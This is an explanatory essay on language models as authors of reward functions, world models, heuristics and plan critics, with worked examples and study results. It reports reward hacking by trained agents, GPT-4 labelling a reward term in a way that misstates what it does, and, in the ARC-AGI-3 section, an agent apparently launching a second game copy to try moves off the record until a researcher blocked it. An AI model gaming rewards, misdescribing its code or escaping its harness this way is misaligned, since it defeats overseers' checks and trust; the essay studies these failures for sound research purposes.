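Names and comments can mislead readers too. In another program for the same hand, GPT-4 added an "angular velocity penalty" and explained that it would discourage high speeds. When the object's speed *ω* exceeds 5, the program subtracts *e*^(−10(*ω* − 5)). This is almost 1 just above the threshold but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so spinning faster nearly eliminates the penalty. The policy's score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, although with one training run per program this could be chance. A reader can find the error in the formula but not in the variable names or GPT-4's explanation, which give the wrong idea of what the reward does.

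### When a shaping term outweighs the goal

Even a correct formula can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the household robot's reward function gives 10 points for putting the mug in the dishwasher, which ends the attempt, and 0.5 points for every step the gripper spends within 5 cm of the mug. The gripper starts beside the mug, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

A robot that finishes the job in 10 steps earns 10 × 0.5 + 10 = 15 points. A robot that holds its gripper next to the mug until the 100-step limit earns 100 × 0.5 = 50, so training will favour hovering. Finishing would earn more only if the limit were below 30 steps. The limit is a simulator setting that does not appear in the reward program, so a person who reads only the program cannot tell which behaviour earns more.

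**Potential-based shaping** avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ(*s*), which estimates how good a state is, and pays for changes in it:

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here *s* and *s′* are the states before and after a step, and *γ* is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of *T* steps, the discounted payments add up to

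*γ*^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*_0),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero whenever an attempt ends, only −Φ(*s*_0) remains. This depends on the starting state, which the policy cannot influence, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

For the robot, let Φ be 0.5 when the gripper is near the mug and 0 otherwise, with *γ* = 1. Staying near the mug now earns no points, and the robot loses 0.5 points when the attempt ends. The robot that finishes gets 9.5 points and the one that hovers gets −0.5, a difference of 10 points, the same as without shaping.

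Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this result in 1999. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), it holds however inaccurate the potential Φ is, and even if Φ changes during training. A language model could therefore supply a poor Φ without changing which policy is best.

The guarantee does not cover the policy that training finds, since a misleading potential can still slow learning or steer it towards a mediocre policy. In the grid worlds of *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for instance, models settled on quickly rewarded strategies before they had discovered the safe one, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. Potential-based shaping also does not fix a wrong goal, so if the 10 points were for putting the mug in the cupboard, they still would be after shaping.

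The guarantee does not cover most reward programs written by language models. Eureka's programs usually give reward at every step for being in a good state, as the 0.5-point term does, and they replace the task's original reward instead of adding to it. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn a goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position, into reward code. The paper describes this code as interpretable, but it is as unconstrained as Eureka's. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) warns that bad model outputs can change the best policy in both systems. It recommends that designers either use the potential-based form or explain why they need something more general.

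Eureka tests reward programs without needing anyone to read them. If a reward makes the robot hover, the policy gets a low fitness score and Eureka discards the program. This catches only the faults that the fitness score measures, and for the humanoid the score measured only forward progress. When Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic statistics with a person's written comments on how the humanoid ran, the resulting policy was a bit slower but had a safer and more stable gait. Twenty students watched videos of this policy and the one with the best fitness score, and a large majority preferred the slower one.

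### A readable program between two networks

In Eureka, GPT-4 writes a reward program that is used to train a second neural network, the policy. A person can work out the reward for any state, but not why GPT-4 chose a distance of 0.1 or what policy will emerge from training. In a planning pipeline, every new plan has to satisfy the formal goal, whereas the reward program affects the policy's weights only during training, and the finished robot runs without it. If the robot encounters a kind of mug that wasn't in its training, the reward program may show what the designers would want, but the policy's weights determine what the robot does.

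Two studies from 2026 examine the two ends of this chain. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks at the programs that a model writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for 13 simulated tasks, mostly small grid worlds, and the researchers usually trained ten policies per condition. The table shows the average success rate on four of the tasks. In DoorKey, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. "Refined" means the model could revise its program up to three times after short training runs.

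| Task | No shaping | First program | Refined | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did better without the reward functions written by the language model. On DoorKey, one such function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. Because 50 steps added up to a full point, the agent learned to walk in circles, and it reached the goal in about 5% of attempts.

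Success on DoorKey averaged 58.3%, but the same model and prompt could produce a reward program that almost always worked or one that almost never did. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on ten different programs with the same random seed, the success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when they trained ten policies on one program with different seeds. In a further test that crossed five programs with five seeds, the choice of program accounted for 96% of the variance, with a 95% interval of 66% to 100%.

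On DoorKey, the difference between success and failure lay in the program's text, which readers could inspect. The program's estimated share of the variance was lower on other tasks, at 50% on KeyCorridor and 7% on a task with a hopping robot, both with very wide intervals.

Better instructions and stronger models removed much of the problem. Claude Opus 5's first programs reached 91.1% on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor when the prompt included a full description of the simulator's interface and a list of common mistakes. Refinement raised both figures to 99.9%. However, across three models and two tasks, none of the six comparisons between first and refined programs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

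The feedback can introduce errors. Wang and colleagues' system warned the model of reward hacking (the agent collecting reward without doing the task) whenever the average reward was high and the success rate was low. The running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. In response, the model removed shaping terms that had been helping. Its revisions look reasonable in the log unless the reader knows the warning was false.

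### Following a reward through to behaviour

The other study, *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026), examines rewards after they have been written. It trained agents to play Connect Four, using a language model's judgements of moves as an extra reward. These rewards were scores in a lookup table rather than a program, but a person could read them just as easily. Of the 9,954 scores, 79.8% agreed in direction with a rule-based analysis of the move. The table gave positive scores to 556 of 3,444 avoidable blunders.

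The agent received a score only if the table contained its exact position and move. In the first set of training runs, this happened for 34% of lookups with one kind of agent and 43% with the other. Someone who had read the whole table still would not know that most lookups returned no score.

Luan and colleagues also found that their own description of the training was wrong. They had written that, in agents built on a language model, bad results would push the model away from the moves it was learning from. The logs of 1,400 updates showed that training had always pushed the model towards those moves, but less strongly after bad results. They could not have discovered this from the diagram or the reward table.

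A separate experiment tested whether a reward that affects learning also improves it. It used a hand-written rule that rewards good Connect Four moves, such as making a threat or blocking the opponent, and trained agents from three random seeds in each of three conditions. Agents rewarded only for the result of the game won 103 of 180 test games (57.2%). When the rule rewarded bad moves and penalised good ones, the agents won 5 (2.8%), so the extra reward clearly influenced what they learned. But when the rule worked as intended, they won only 84 (46.7%). Three seeds are too few to be sure that the rule did harm, and for one seed the agents won 27 games both with and without it. Still, most Connect Four players who read the rule would have expected it to help.

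## World models predicted by a model or written as code: agents on ARC-AGI-3

Besides a goal, a planner needs a world model, which it relies on at every step of every plan. In the planning problems above, the world model was the PDDL domain file, which a person had usually written.

A language model can serve an agent's planner in two ways. It can predict the next state each time the planner needs it, or it can write a program that calculates the next state, which the planner then runs without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language model in the second case as the author of the world model, not the world model itself. An architecture diagram can show the same box for both, but a person can read the world model's rules only when they are written as a program.

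### Asking the model for every next state

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested the first approach on GPT-4. The researchers recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 text games and used 2,954 of them. GPT-4 received a list of objects and their properties, an action and, in most conditions, the game's rules, and had to write the next state. The researchers separated the direct effects of an action from changes that the environment makes by itself. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the tap running is a direct effect, and the cup filling up is a change made by the environment.

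GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes correctly and at most 49.7% of the environment's own changes. When it had to predict both together, its best score on transitions where something changed was 59.9%. Many errors involved arithmetic, common sense or science, such as working out a temperature. Four of the researchers averaged 80% on the same task, using a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time.

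If each prediction is right with probability *p* and one error makes every later prediction wrong, a plan of *t* steps is right with probability *p*^*t*. With *p* = 0.599 and ten steps, this is 0.6%. The estimate is rough because the probability varies from step to step, but it shows why a moderate-sounding accuracy is useless for planning.

Training greatly improves prediction in small, regular worlds. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted the simulation's next text exactly in 35% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the prompt contained examples. Three examples raised GPT-5's score from 35% to 67%, so part of the difficulty was probably matching the expected wording. A much smaller model, trained on 40,000 recorded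 playthroughs, reached 99.87%.

Li and colleagues also let agents act inside the trained model and then replayed their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often, on average, as those of agents that had acted in the real environment from the start. In a simulated online shop, where the model had to make up search results, the figure was 67%. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that on the text games from 2024, a small trained model roughly matched GPT-4 overall but still did worse on the transitions that changed something.

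Newer general-purpose models still have this problem. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on software tools such as a fund-management system. The models received the complete state, the action and the code that carries out the action. Every model predicted the state correctly at least 97% of the time when nothing was supposed to change, but all of them did much worse when several values changed at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 22% of the states right when one or two items changed, 8.5% when three to six changed and 4% when seven or more did.

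These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the models ran without step-by-step reasoning in the main test, and some stored values may have depended on information they did not have, such as the current time. A bigger worry for someone reading the run record is that the predicted messages were often right when the predicted state was wrong. On the transitions with three to six changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote exactly the right message to the user 76.5% of the time but the right underlying state only 8.5% of the time, so someone who read only the messages would have thought the simulation was working.

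### Writing the simulator once

The models in that test already had the code that determined the answer, and running it on a computer would have given the right answer every time. The second approach is based on writing and running code.

Early attempts to write world models as code were unreliable. In *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 wrote text games as Python programs, and the games modelled the physical world accurately in only 51% of three-step sequences. One game required the player to put the soil back in a hole before burying a treasure box in it. A person can find this mistake by reading the program or playing the game.

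Later systems test the program against experience. In 2024, Tang, Key and Ellis introduced WorldCoder, which writes Python functions for the state, the transitions and the reward. According to *CASSANDRA* (2026), WorldCoder stores the transitions it has observed and normally revises the code until the code explains all of them. After that, planning needs no further calls to the language model, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), Dainese and colleagues introduced GIF-MCTS, which uses a tree search to decide which version of a program to extend or repair. They expected such programs to lead to fast and interpretable agents. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues gave a language model the rules of board and card games, along with some recorded games. Their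 system turns the recordings into unit tests (small automatic pass-or-fail checks) and revises several candidate programs until one passes every test or the budget runs out.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on three small worlds with stated rules. In one, a software team accumulates technical debt, and every four units of debt add a bug. A small language model either wrote a program for each world or predicted each state itself. The programs were exactly right on all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while the step-by-step predictions were not exactly right on any. The program for the software team also ran about 47,000 times faster than the model's predictions. A stronger model would predict better, so these results do not show how accurately current systems would predict. However, the program's advantage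 does not depend on the model's strength, because a correct program stays correct however long the plan is.

Code works only where someone can state the rules. It is easy to write a program that tracks whether a dishwasher door is open, but hard to write one that covers everything a dishwasher might do to a hand-painted mug. In *Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, 2026), a coding agent keeps the facts of a game world in code, such as who rules a city after an assassination, and a video model draws the scene. A person can read the code, but the video model is another trained network.

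### How the ARC-AGI-3 agents work

The clearest recent test of world models written as code uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March 2026. Frontier AI systems scored below 1% at the time. The games come without instructions, so players must work out what each action does and what the goal is. The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many levels a player completes and how many actions it uses compared with people who are new to the game. Only moves in the real game count, so it helps to try moves in a simulator first.

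Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can edit files and run programs. The agent receives no information about particular games and works in a loop:

1. **Observe.** The agent takes actions in the game, and the system saves the resulting frames.
2. **Write a model.** The agent fills in Python templates with its current theory of the game. One file calculates the next state, another reconstructs the state and draws it as a frame, and a third plans.
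3. **Replay.** A verifier runs the recorded actions through the program and compares the predicted frames with the saved ones. In the later version of the system, every cell of a 64 × 64 frame has to match, and so does the game's status.
4. **Simplify.** A fixed controller script asks the agent to replace special cases with shared rules, and the agent has to keep the program consistent with the recordings.
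5. **Plan.** The planner looks for a sequence of actions that completes the level inside the program.
6. **Act.** A plan executor carries out the sequence in the real game and stops as soon as a frame differs from the prediction. The agent then has a new observation to explain.

The agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% on average with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4.

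The system is less modular than it looks, because the same Codex agent writes and runs both the readable world model and the planner, and the loop consists mostly of instructions. The agent could also bypass the plan executor and send actions straight to the game. In an older, less secure version of the system, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could have tried out moves without affecting its score. Such a copy is a perfect simulator, so an agent that has one no longer needs the world model it wrote. Rodionov discovered the incident by auditing earlier runs, then blocked this route and excluded the old results.

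### The July 2026 ablation

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran an ablation study, comparing four versions of a simplified agent to find out which of its parts matter. All four could write and run Python. The textual version only had to keep a description of the game in English. The executable version also had to maintain a world model and a planner as code, in any form. The simplification version added the prompts to simplify. The verification version added fixed templates, the replay programs and the requirement to reproduce every recorded frame.

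The table gives the average scores on the 25 public games. "High" and "xhigh" are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and setting | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

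Requiring the agent to maintain a program did not help by itself. The executable version scored higher than the textual version in one setting and lower in three, though one of those three differences was less than a point. Adding simplification raised the score by 3 to 8 points in three settings and lowered it by 3 points with the weakest model and setting. Rodionov had suspected that repeated rewriting could damage a half-formed theory.

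The verification version scored highest every time, but its lead over the simplification version ranged from 0.62 to 8.56 points. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the textual version. The results do not isolate the effect of replay, because the verification version also received templates and helper programs, and no version had verification without simplification.

Each version played each game only once per setting, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. In one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 4.76, while the textual version scored 90.56. That game lowered the verification version's average by 3.4 points relative to the textual version, which is more than the gap between any two neighbouring columns in the table's last row. The model and reasoning setting had a more consistent effect, since every version improved with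 the stronger model and with more reasoning.

A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol makes the program look even less necessary. At the highest reasoning setting, both the textual and the verification versions completed all 183 levels. The textual version scored 95.97 with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version scored 98.77 but used more than three times as many tokens as the textual version. The games were public before the model came out, so its training data may have included material about them.

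The textual version leaves a description of the agent's theory in English, which most people can read more easily than Python. But readers can't replay recorded moves through an English description to check whether it predicts them, as they can with code. If developers decide that the code version's few extra points aren't worth the extra tokens, readers will lose this way of testing the agent's theory.

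### Thirty recorded moves out of a hundred

Replay shows that a program agrees with every recorded transition, but it doesn't test the program on unrecorded ones. Suppose a game has a token that moves around a grid of 25 cells. The player can move it up, down, left or right, so there are 25 × 4 = 100 combinations of state and action. The agent has recorded 30 of them, and in every one the token moved one cell in the chosen direction.

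The agent might have written either of these programs, where `x` and `y` are the column and row, numbered from 0 to 4:

```
# Program A
def step(x, y, dx, dy):
    return min(max(x + dx, 0), 4), min(max(y + dy, 0), 4)

# Program B
def step(x, y, dx, dy):
    return (x + dx) % 5, (y + dy) % 5
```

When a token moves against the edge of the grid, program A leaves it where it is, while program B moves it to the opposite side because `% 5` turns 5 into 0 and −1 into 4. The programs give different results for the 20 combinations that push the token against an edge and the same results for the other 80. All 30 recorded moves are among those 80, so both programs get a perfect score on the replay test.

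The difference matters as soon as the agent plans. To move the token from the left edge of a row to the right edge, a planner that uses program A moves right four times, while one that uses program B moves left once. If the real game has walls, the move left fails. The plan executor would detect the failure, and the failed move would become the 31st recording and rule out program B. The agent would lose only one action here, but it would lose the whole attempt in a game where hitting a wall ends it.

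A program would also pass replay if it memorised the 30 recorded results and returned nonsense for the other 70 combinations. Each of these 70 could lead to any of 25 cells, so 25^70 complete transition tables fit the recordings. The prompts to simplify are useful because nearly all of these tables would need long lists of exceptions. But simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between programs A and B. Both use one rule for the whole grid, and B, the shorter one, would be wrong in a game with walls.

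Schwoebel and colleagues argue that with a code world model, coherence is "a property you check, not one you infer". This is true for this grid, because a person can run either program on all 100 combinations in a fraction of a second and confirm that the token always lands on a real cell and that the same move always has the same result. There is no such guarantee for a language model that predicts each state, because its answer to the same question may change with the wording of the prompt. But both programs are coherent, and at most one of them describes the game. A person still has to infer which one, and the 30 recordings contain no evidence about it.

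Schwoebel and colleagues accept this limit, writing that passing their checks shows that a program runs and respects the constraints its designer declared, but not that its rules are right. When a weaker model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, although none was exactly right in every branch. In larger games, even coherence is hard to check completely. A frame in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, so there are too many possible frames to run a program on each one.

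However, the program does expose the assumption. A reader who sees `% 5` can search the recordings for a token crossing the edge and find none. Another program could list the 20 combinations on which A and B disagree, and the agent could then test one. Rodionov suspects that some of his agent's failures came from committing too early to a wrong model and then refining it. He similarly suggests that the agent keep track of competing theories and choose actions that could disprove its current one.

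### Which moves enter the record

An agent's theory of the game influences which evidence it collects, so its recordings are not a random sample. An agent on its way to a target, for example, has little reason to walk into a wall. If the 30 combinations had been a random sample, the chance of missing all 20 edge moves would have been about 1 in 3,300.

Random recordings have the opposite weakness, since they miss situations that only a skilled player reaches. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this with a small board game that had an extra tie-break rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could score perfectly on a replay test of random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the states a planner visited. Even so, a planner using such a program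 won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had them.

If a rule comes up in a proportion *r* of random games, the chance that it appears in none of *N* games is (1 − *r*)^*N*. For this rule, the chance is 60% with 20 games and about 8% with 100. Aguilar Martín estimates the expected damage by multiplying this chance by the drop in win rate from playing without the rule, here 0.091. The estimate assumes that the language model will write the rule correctly once it appears in the recordings. But in his experiments, models from the GPT-5 family encoded the rules they had been told about and did not work out the missing one, even from many examples.

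This seems to conflict with the ARC-AGI-3 results, in which models from the same family worked out whole games without a rulebook. The difference may be that the ARC agents could choose their own experiments and typically worked for hours, while the board-game pipeline allowed at most five rounds of revision. Or a model with a written rulebook may treat it as complete. Both explanations are guesses, but if the second is right, giving a model more documentation could make it less likely to notice what the documentation leaves out.

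Better test playthroughs can fix some of this. Aguilar Martín built a second game, with hidden information, in which a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random playthroughs and then lost every match. When he replaced one of the 2,000 with a playthrough by a competent planner, the test detected the fault. He designed this game to defeat random testing, so the result shows that random testing can miss such a fault, but not how often it does.

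### Reading a program that a model has revised for hours

A reader of program B can see that the model chose a column and a row as its variables, but not why, because the reason lies in the model's weights. Perhaps the model inferred them from the frames, or perhaps it had seen many games with wrapping grids in training. The second possibility is realistic. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which found cases where agents applied an unsuitable idea from a familiar game.

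Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones because there is no line of code to check. Someone could find the missing tie-break by comparing the program with the board game's rulebook, but ARC-AGI-3 games have no rulebook. The verification version marks some of its gaps. If the agent can't explain a visual detail, it can override that part of the frame by hand ("modeling debt" in the prompt), and the verifier then prints a warning. The verifier doesn't warn about a rule that has never come into play, because the warnings cover only what the agent knows it hasn't explained.

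A reader also cannot assume that the program guided the agent's actions. In the July study, the controller did not check how the agent's programs contributed to its choice of moves, and the prompts did not mention the plan executor. Checking this would require comparing the planner's output with the actions in the run record, move by move. If they differ, the program may describe the game correctly without explaining what the agent did.

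The last difficulty is length. The two programs above have one working line each, but in the July study the agent kept revising its code during ARC-AGI-3 playthroughs, half of which took longer than 4 hours and 26 minutes. The longest took 53 hours. The simplification prompts call for fewer special cases but set no numerical target, and the scores measure how well the agent plays, not whether a person can follow its program. Tidy names can also mislead, as Eureka's mislabelled speed penalty showed. A direct test would be to give programmers the final code for a game and ask them to predict, without running it, the results of moves the agent never tried. Rodionov has published the programs, so other researchers could run this test.

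## Language models as heuristics and critics: LLM-Modulo planning

Even with a correct goal and world model, a planner still has to find a plan, which a heuristic helps it do, and a critic has to decide whether the agent should carry that plan out. A language model can do either job, but a bad critic can do a kind of harm that a bad heuristic can't.

### How a search uses a heuristic

The household robot's search added the steps already taken to the estimated number of steps left. Greedy best-first search, a common variant, uses only the estimate *h*(*s*). It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the state with the lowest estimate, applies every legal action to it, adds the resulting states to the list, and repeats until it reaches a state that contains every goal fact.

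The search takes the legal actions from the domain file and tests the goal itself, so the heuristic mainly affects the order in which the search explores states. If a language model gave every state a random estimate, the search might run out of time, but any plan it found would still be valid. A heuristic can also make the search miss a solution, because many planners discard states with an infinite estimate. The user might then get no plan, which is better than getting an invalid one.

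In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as Python functions for eight planning domains. Each model received the domain file, two example tasks and sample heuristics for other domains, and wrote 25 candidates per domain. A script kept the candidate that solved the most training tasks. With the functions written by DeepSeek R1, the best of the models, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks. The same planner solved 243 with *h*^FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic.

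DeepSeek R1's heuristics did not help everywhere. On the floor-painting domain, its function solved only 4 of 90 tasks, compared with 10 for *h*^FF. On a lift-scheduling domain, it solved all 90, but its plans had up to 1,500 steps, while those found with *h*^FF never exceeded 800. Every plan was valid despite the weak guidance.

### Scores and the code that computes them

A language model can also score each state directly when the search reaches it. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, works roughly like this.

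In the tower problem from the Planetarium section, c sits on a, b stands beside them, and the user wants a on b on c. The two legal first moves are taking c off a and picking up b. If the model gives the resulting states scores of 2 and 4, a reader can tell from the run record why the search explored the first state before the second, but not why the model chose those scores. The model may have recognised that c was in the way, or the order in which the prompt listed the blocks may have influenced it.

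DeepSeek R1's Blocks World function produces the same two numbers, and a reader can see why from its code. It adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of a misplaced one. The goal specifies where a and b belong. Once c is off a, both a and b are misplaced with nothing on top, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the arm picks up b instead, a still has c on top, which gives 3 + 1 = 4. Removing c ranks ahead of picking up b because c covers a block that has to move.

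A reader can also find the function's flaws without running it. For a pile of ten misplaced blocks, the function returns 10 + 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 100 because it counts the upper blocks again for every block below them, but 40 steps are enough to put every block on the table and rebuild.

Another of DeepSeek R1's functions is for a domain in which a worker collects spanners to tighten nuts. It computes shortest paths through an arbitrary map, although the locations in every task form a one-way corridor. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the domain file does not include this information, and that the model could arguably have written a simpler function if that information had been included.

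*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) has models write heuristics in the programming language Rust, and likewise notes that people can inspect, debug and test them. This readability need not reduce performance. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's code solved 373 tasks. The strongest learned heuristic, which was trained statistically on each domain, solved 371, even though it ran in a much faster planner. People still can't tell from the code why the model produced this way of counting blocks.

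### The LLM-Modulo loop

In a generate-and-test loop, the model proposes whole plans and a critic decides which of them to accept. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop of this kind. They argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans reliably, but were good at suggesting candidates. Their loop has four steps:

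1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A translator, which may also be a language model, converts the plan into whatever format each critic needs.
3. The critics test the plan.
4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

Hard critics test whether a plan is correct. They are programs, such as a simulator, a script that checks a trip's cost against the budget, or VAL, a widely used plan validator. VAL is sound, meaning it accepts only plans that are valid under the formal description it is given. Soft critics, which are often language models, judge things such as style and the user's preferences.

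For the household robot, a hard critic would reject a plan to put the mug in the dishwasher while the door is shut. A soft critic would judge whether a hand-painted mug should go in the dishwasher. Every plan must pass the hard critics, so a mistake by the soft critic can't make the robot push a mug against a closed door. That mistake can still lead the robot to ruin the mug, because the hard critics' formal rules don't cover paint.

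With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. It solved only about 10% of problems in Mystery Blocks World, a version that disguises the names of the actions and facts. In all three domains, the user received either a valid plan or no plan.

This guarantee depends on what the hard critic receives. No plan checker catches a wrong formal goal, such as the upside-down tower. The translator can also introduce errors. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 convert plans written in English into input for a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal system satisfies a stated property. About 7% of the conversions produced no usable verdict, and the verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate. GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate when it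 judged the plans itself.

For GPT-4o, the figures were 52% with the model checker and 80% without it. Some of GPT-5's formal versions passed even though they did not fully reflect the original plan. The model checker's proof applied to the formal version, which a language model had written.

### How many wrong plans get past a critic

Suppose 20% of the plans a model proposes are right, and the critic accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 plans, the critic accepts 18 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 8 of the 26 accepted plans, or about 31%, are wrong.

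More attempts don't reduce this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *a* be the probability that a proposal is both right and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. After up to *N* attempts, the probability that the loop has returned a right plan is

*S*_*N* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, which here is 0.18/0.26 ≈ 69%. The table compares this critic with a sound one, which also accepts 90% of correct plans but never accepts a wrong one.

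| Attempts allowed | Unreliable critic: right plan | Unreliable critic: wrong plan | Sound critic: right plan | Sound critic: wrong plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| 5 | 54% | 24% | 63% | 0% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 98% | 0% |

With the sound critic, extra attempts turn failures into right plans. With the unreliable critic, they also turn failures into wrong plans.

The share of wrong plans stays at 31% only if every task is equally hard. Suppose the model's proposals are right 50% of the time on half of the tasks and 2% of the time on the others. With one attempt per task, 24% of accepted plans are wrong. With unlimited attempts, the figure rises to 47%, because the loop repeats on the hard tasks until a wrong plan is accepted.

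Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming tasks where a small set of unit tests served as the critic. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. With a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for a weak model it could be zero if the penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program.

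A designer can make an unreliable critic much less dangerous, without changing the model, by using it to filter proposals before they reach VAL instead of letting it make the final decision. VAL then catches the invalid plans the critic lets through, and the critic's wrong rejections only lead to extra attempts.

### GPT-4 checking its own answers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested what happens when a model makes that decision about its own work. GPT-4 proposed an answer, a second call to GPT-4 criticised it, and this repeated for up to 15 rounds. The tasks, with 100 problems each, were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, and the ordinary and disguised versions of Blocks World.

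The table shows the percentage solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 25 times, without feedback, until a sound checker accepted an answer.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker, reporting first error | Sound checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocks World | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
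| Mystery Blocks World | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Self-criticism helped only in ordinary Blocks World. A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts shows why. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop usually discarded a right answer and moved on to a worse one. Of the 30 colourings it accepted, 25 were wrong. In Blocks World, 64 of the 195 plans it accepted were wrong, about a third, which is close to the 31% in the example above.

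GPT-4's criticism in English did not reliably match these verdicts. Given expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some expressions that it had evaluated correctly. In graph colouring, its criticism included connections that did not exist.

Even accurate criticism often made little difference. In three of the four tasks, repeating the original prompt worked at least as well as reporting the first error, although the repeated prompts had 25 attempts and the feedback loop only 15. So when a run record shows a better plan after a criticism, the criticism may not have caused the improvement. In ordinary Blocks World, however, naming the first error raised the score to 87%, from 60% when the checker reported only that the plan was wrong.

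### Model critics in 2025 and 2026

These results are for GPT-4, and later models are much better critics. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the domain's rules and told it to check each action's preconditions and write down the next state. Critiquing its own plans this way raised its score on small Blocks World problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. A majority vote over five critiques brought the results close to those with a perfect checker. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve in Blocks World.

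The method asks the model to perform the checks that VAL runs automatically and to write out the states as it goes. A person can compare these states with the rules, which is easier than assessing a verdict alone. The model may still carry out some checks incorrectly.

GPT-5 was far more accurate still as a direct judge, at 99.6%. The rates published by Ramani and colleagues imply that it accepted about 0.5% of invalid plans, although this estimate rests on very few errors. If 20% of proposals are right, about 2% of the plans that such a critic accepts would be wrong, compared with about 19% if only 2% of proposals are right. An excellent critic may therefore be good enough for easy tasks but still accept many wrong plans on tasks that the planner rarely solves.

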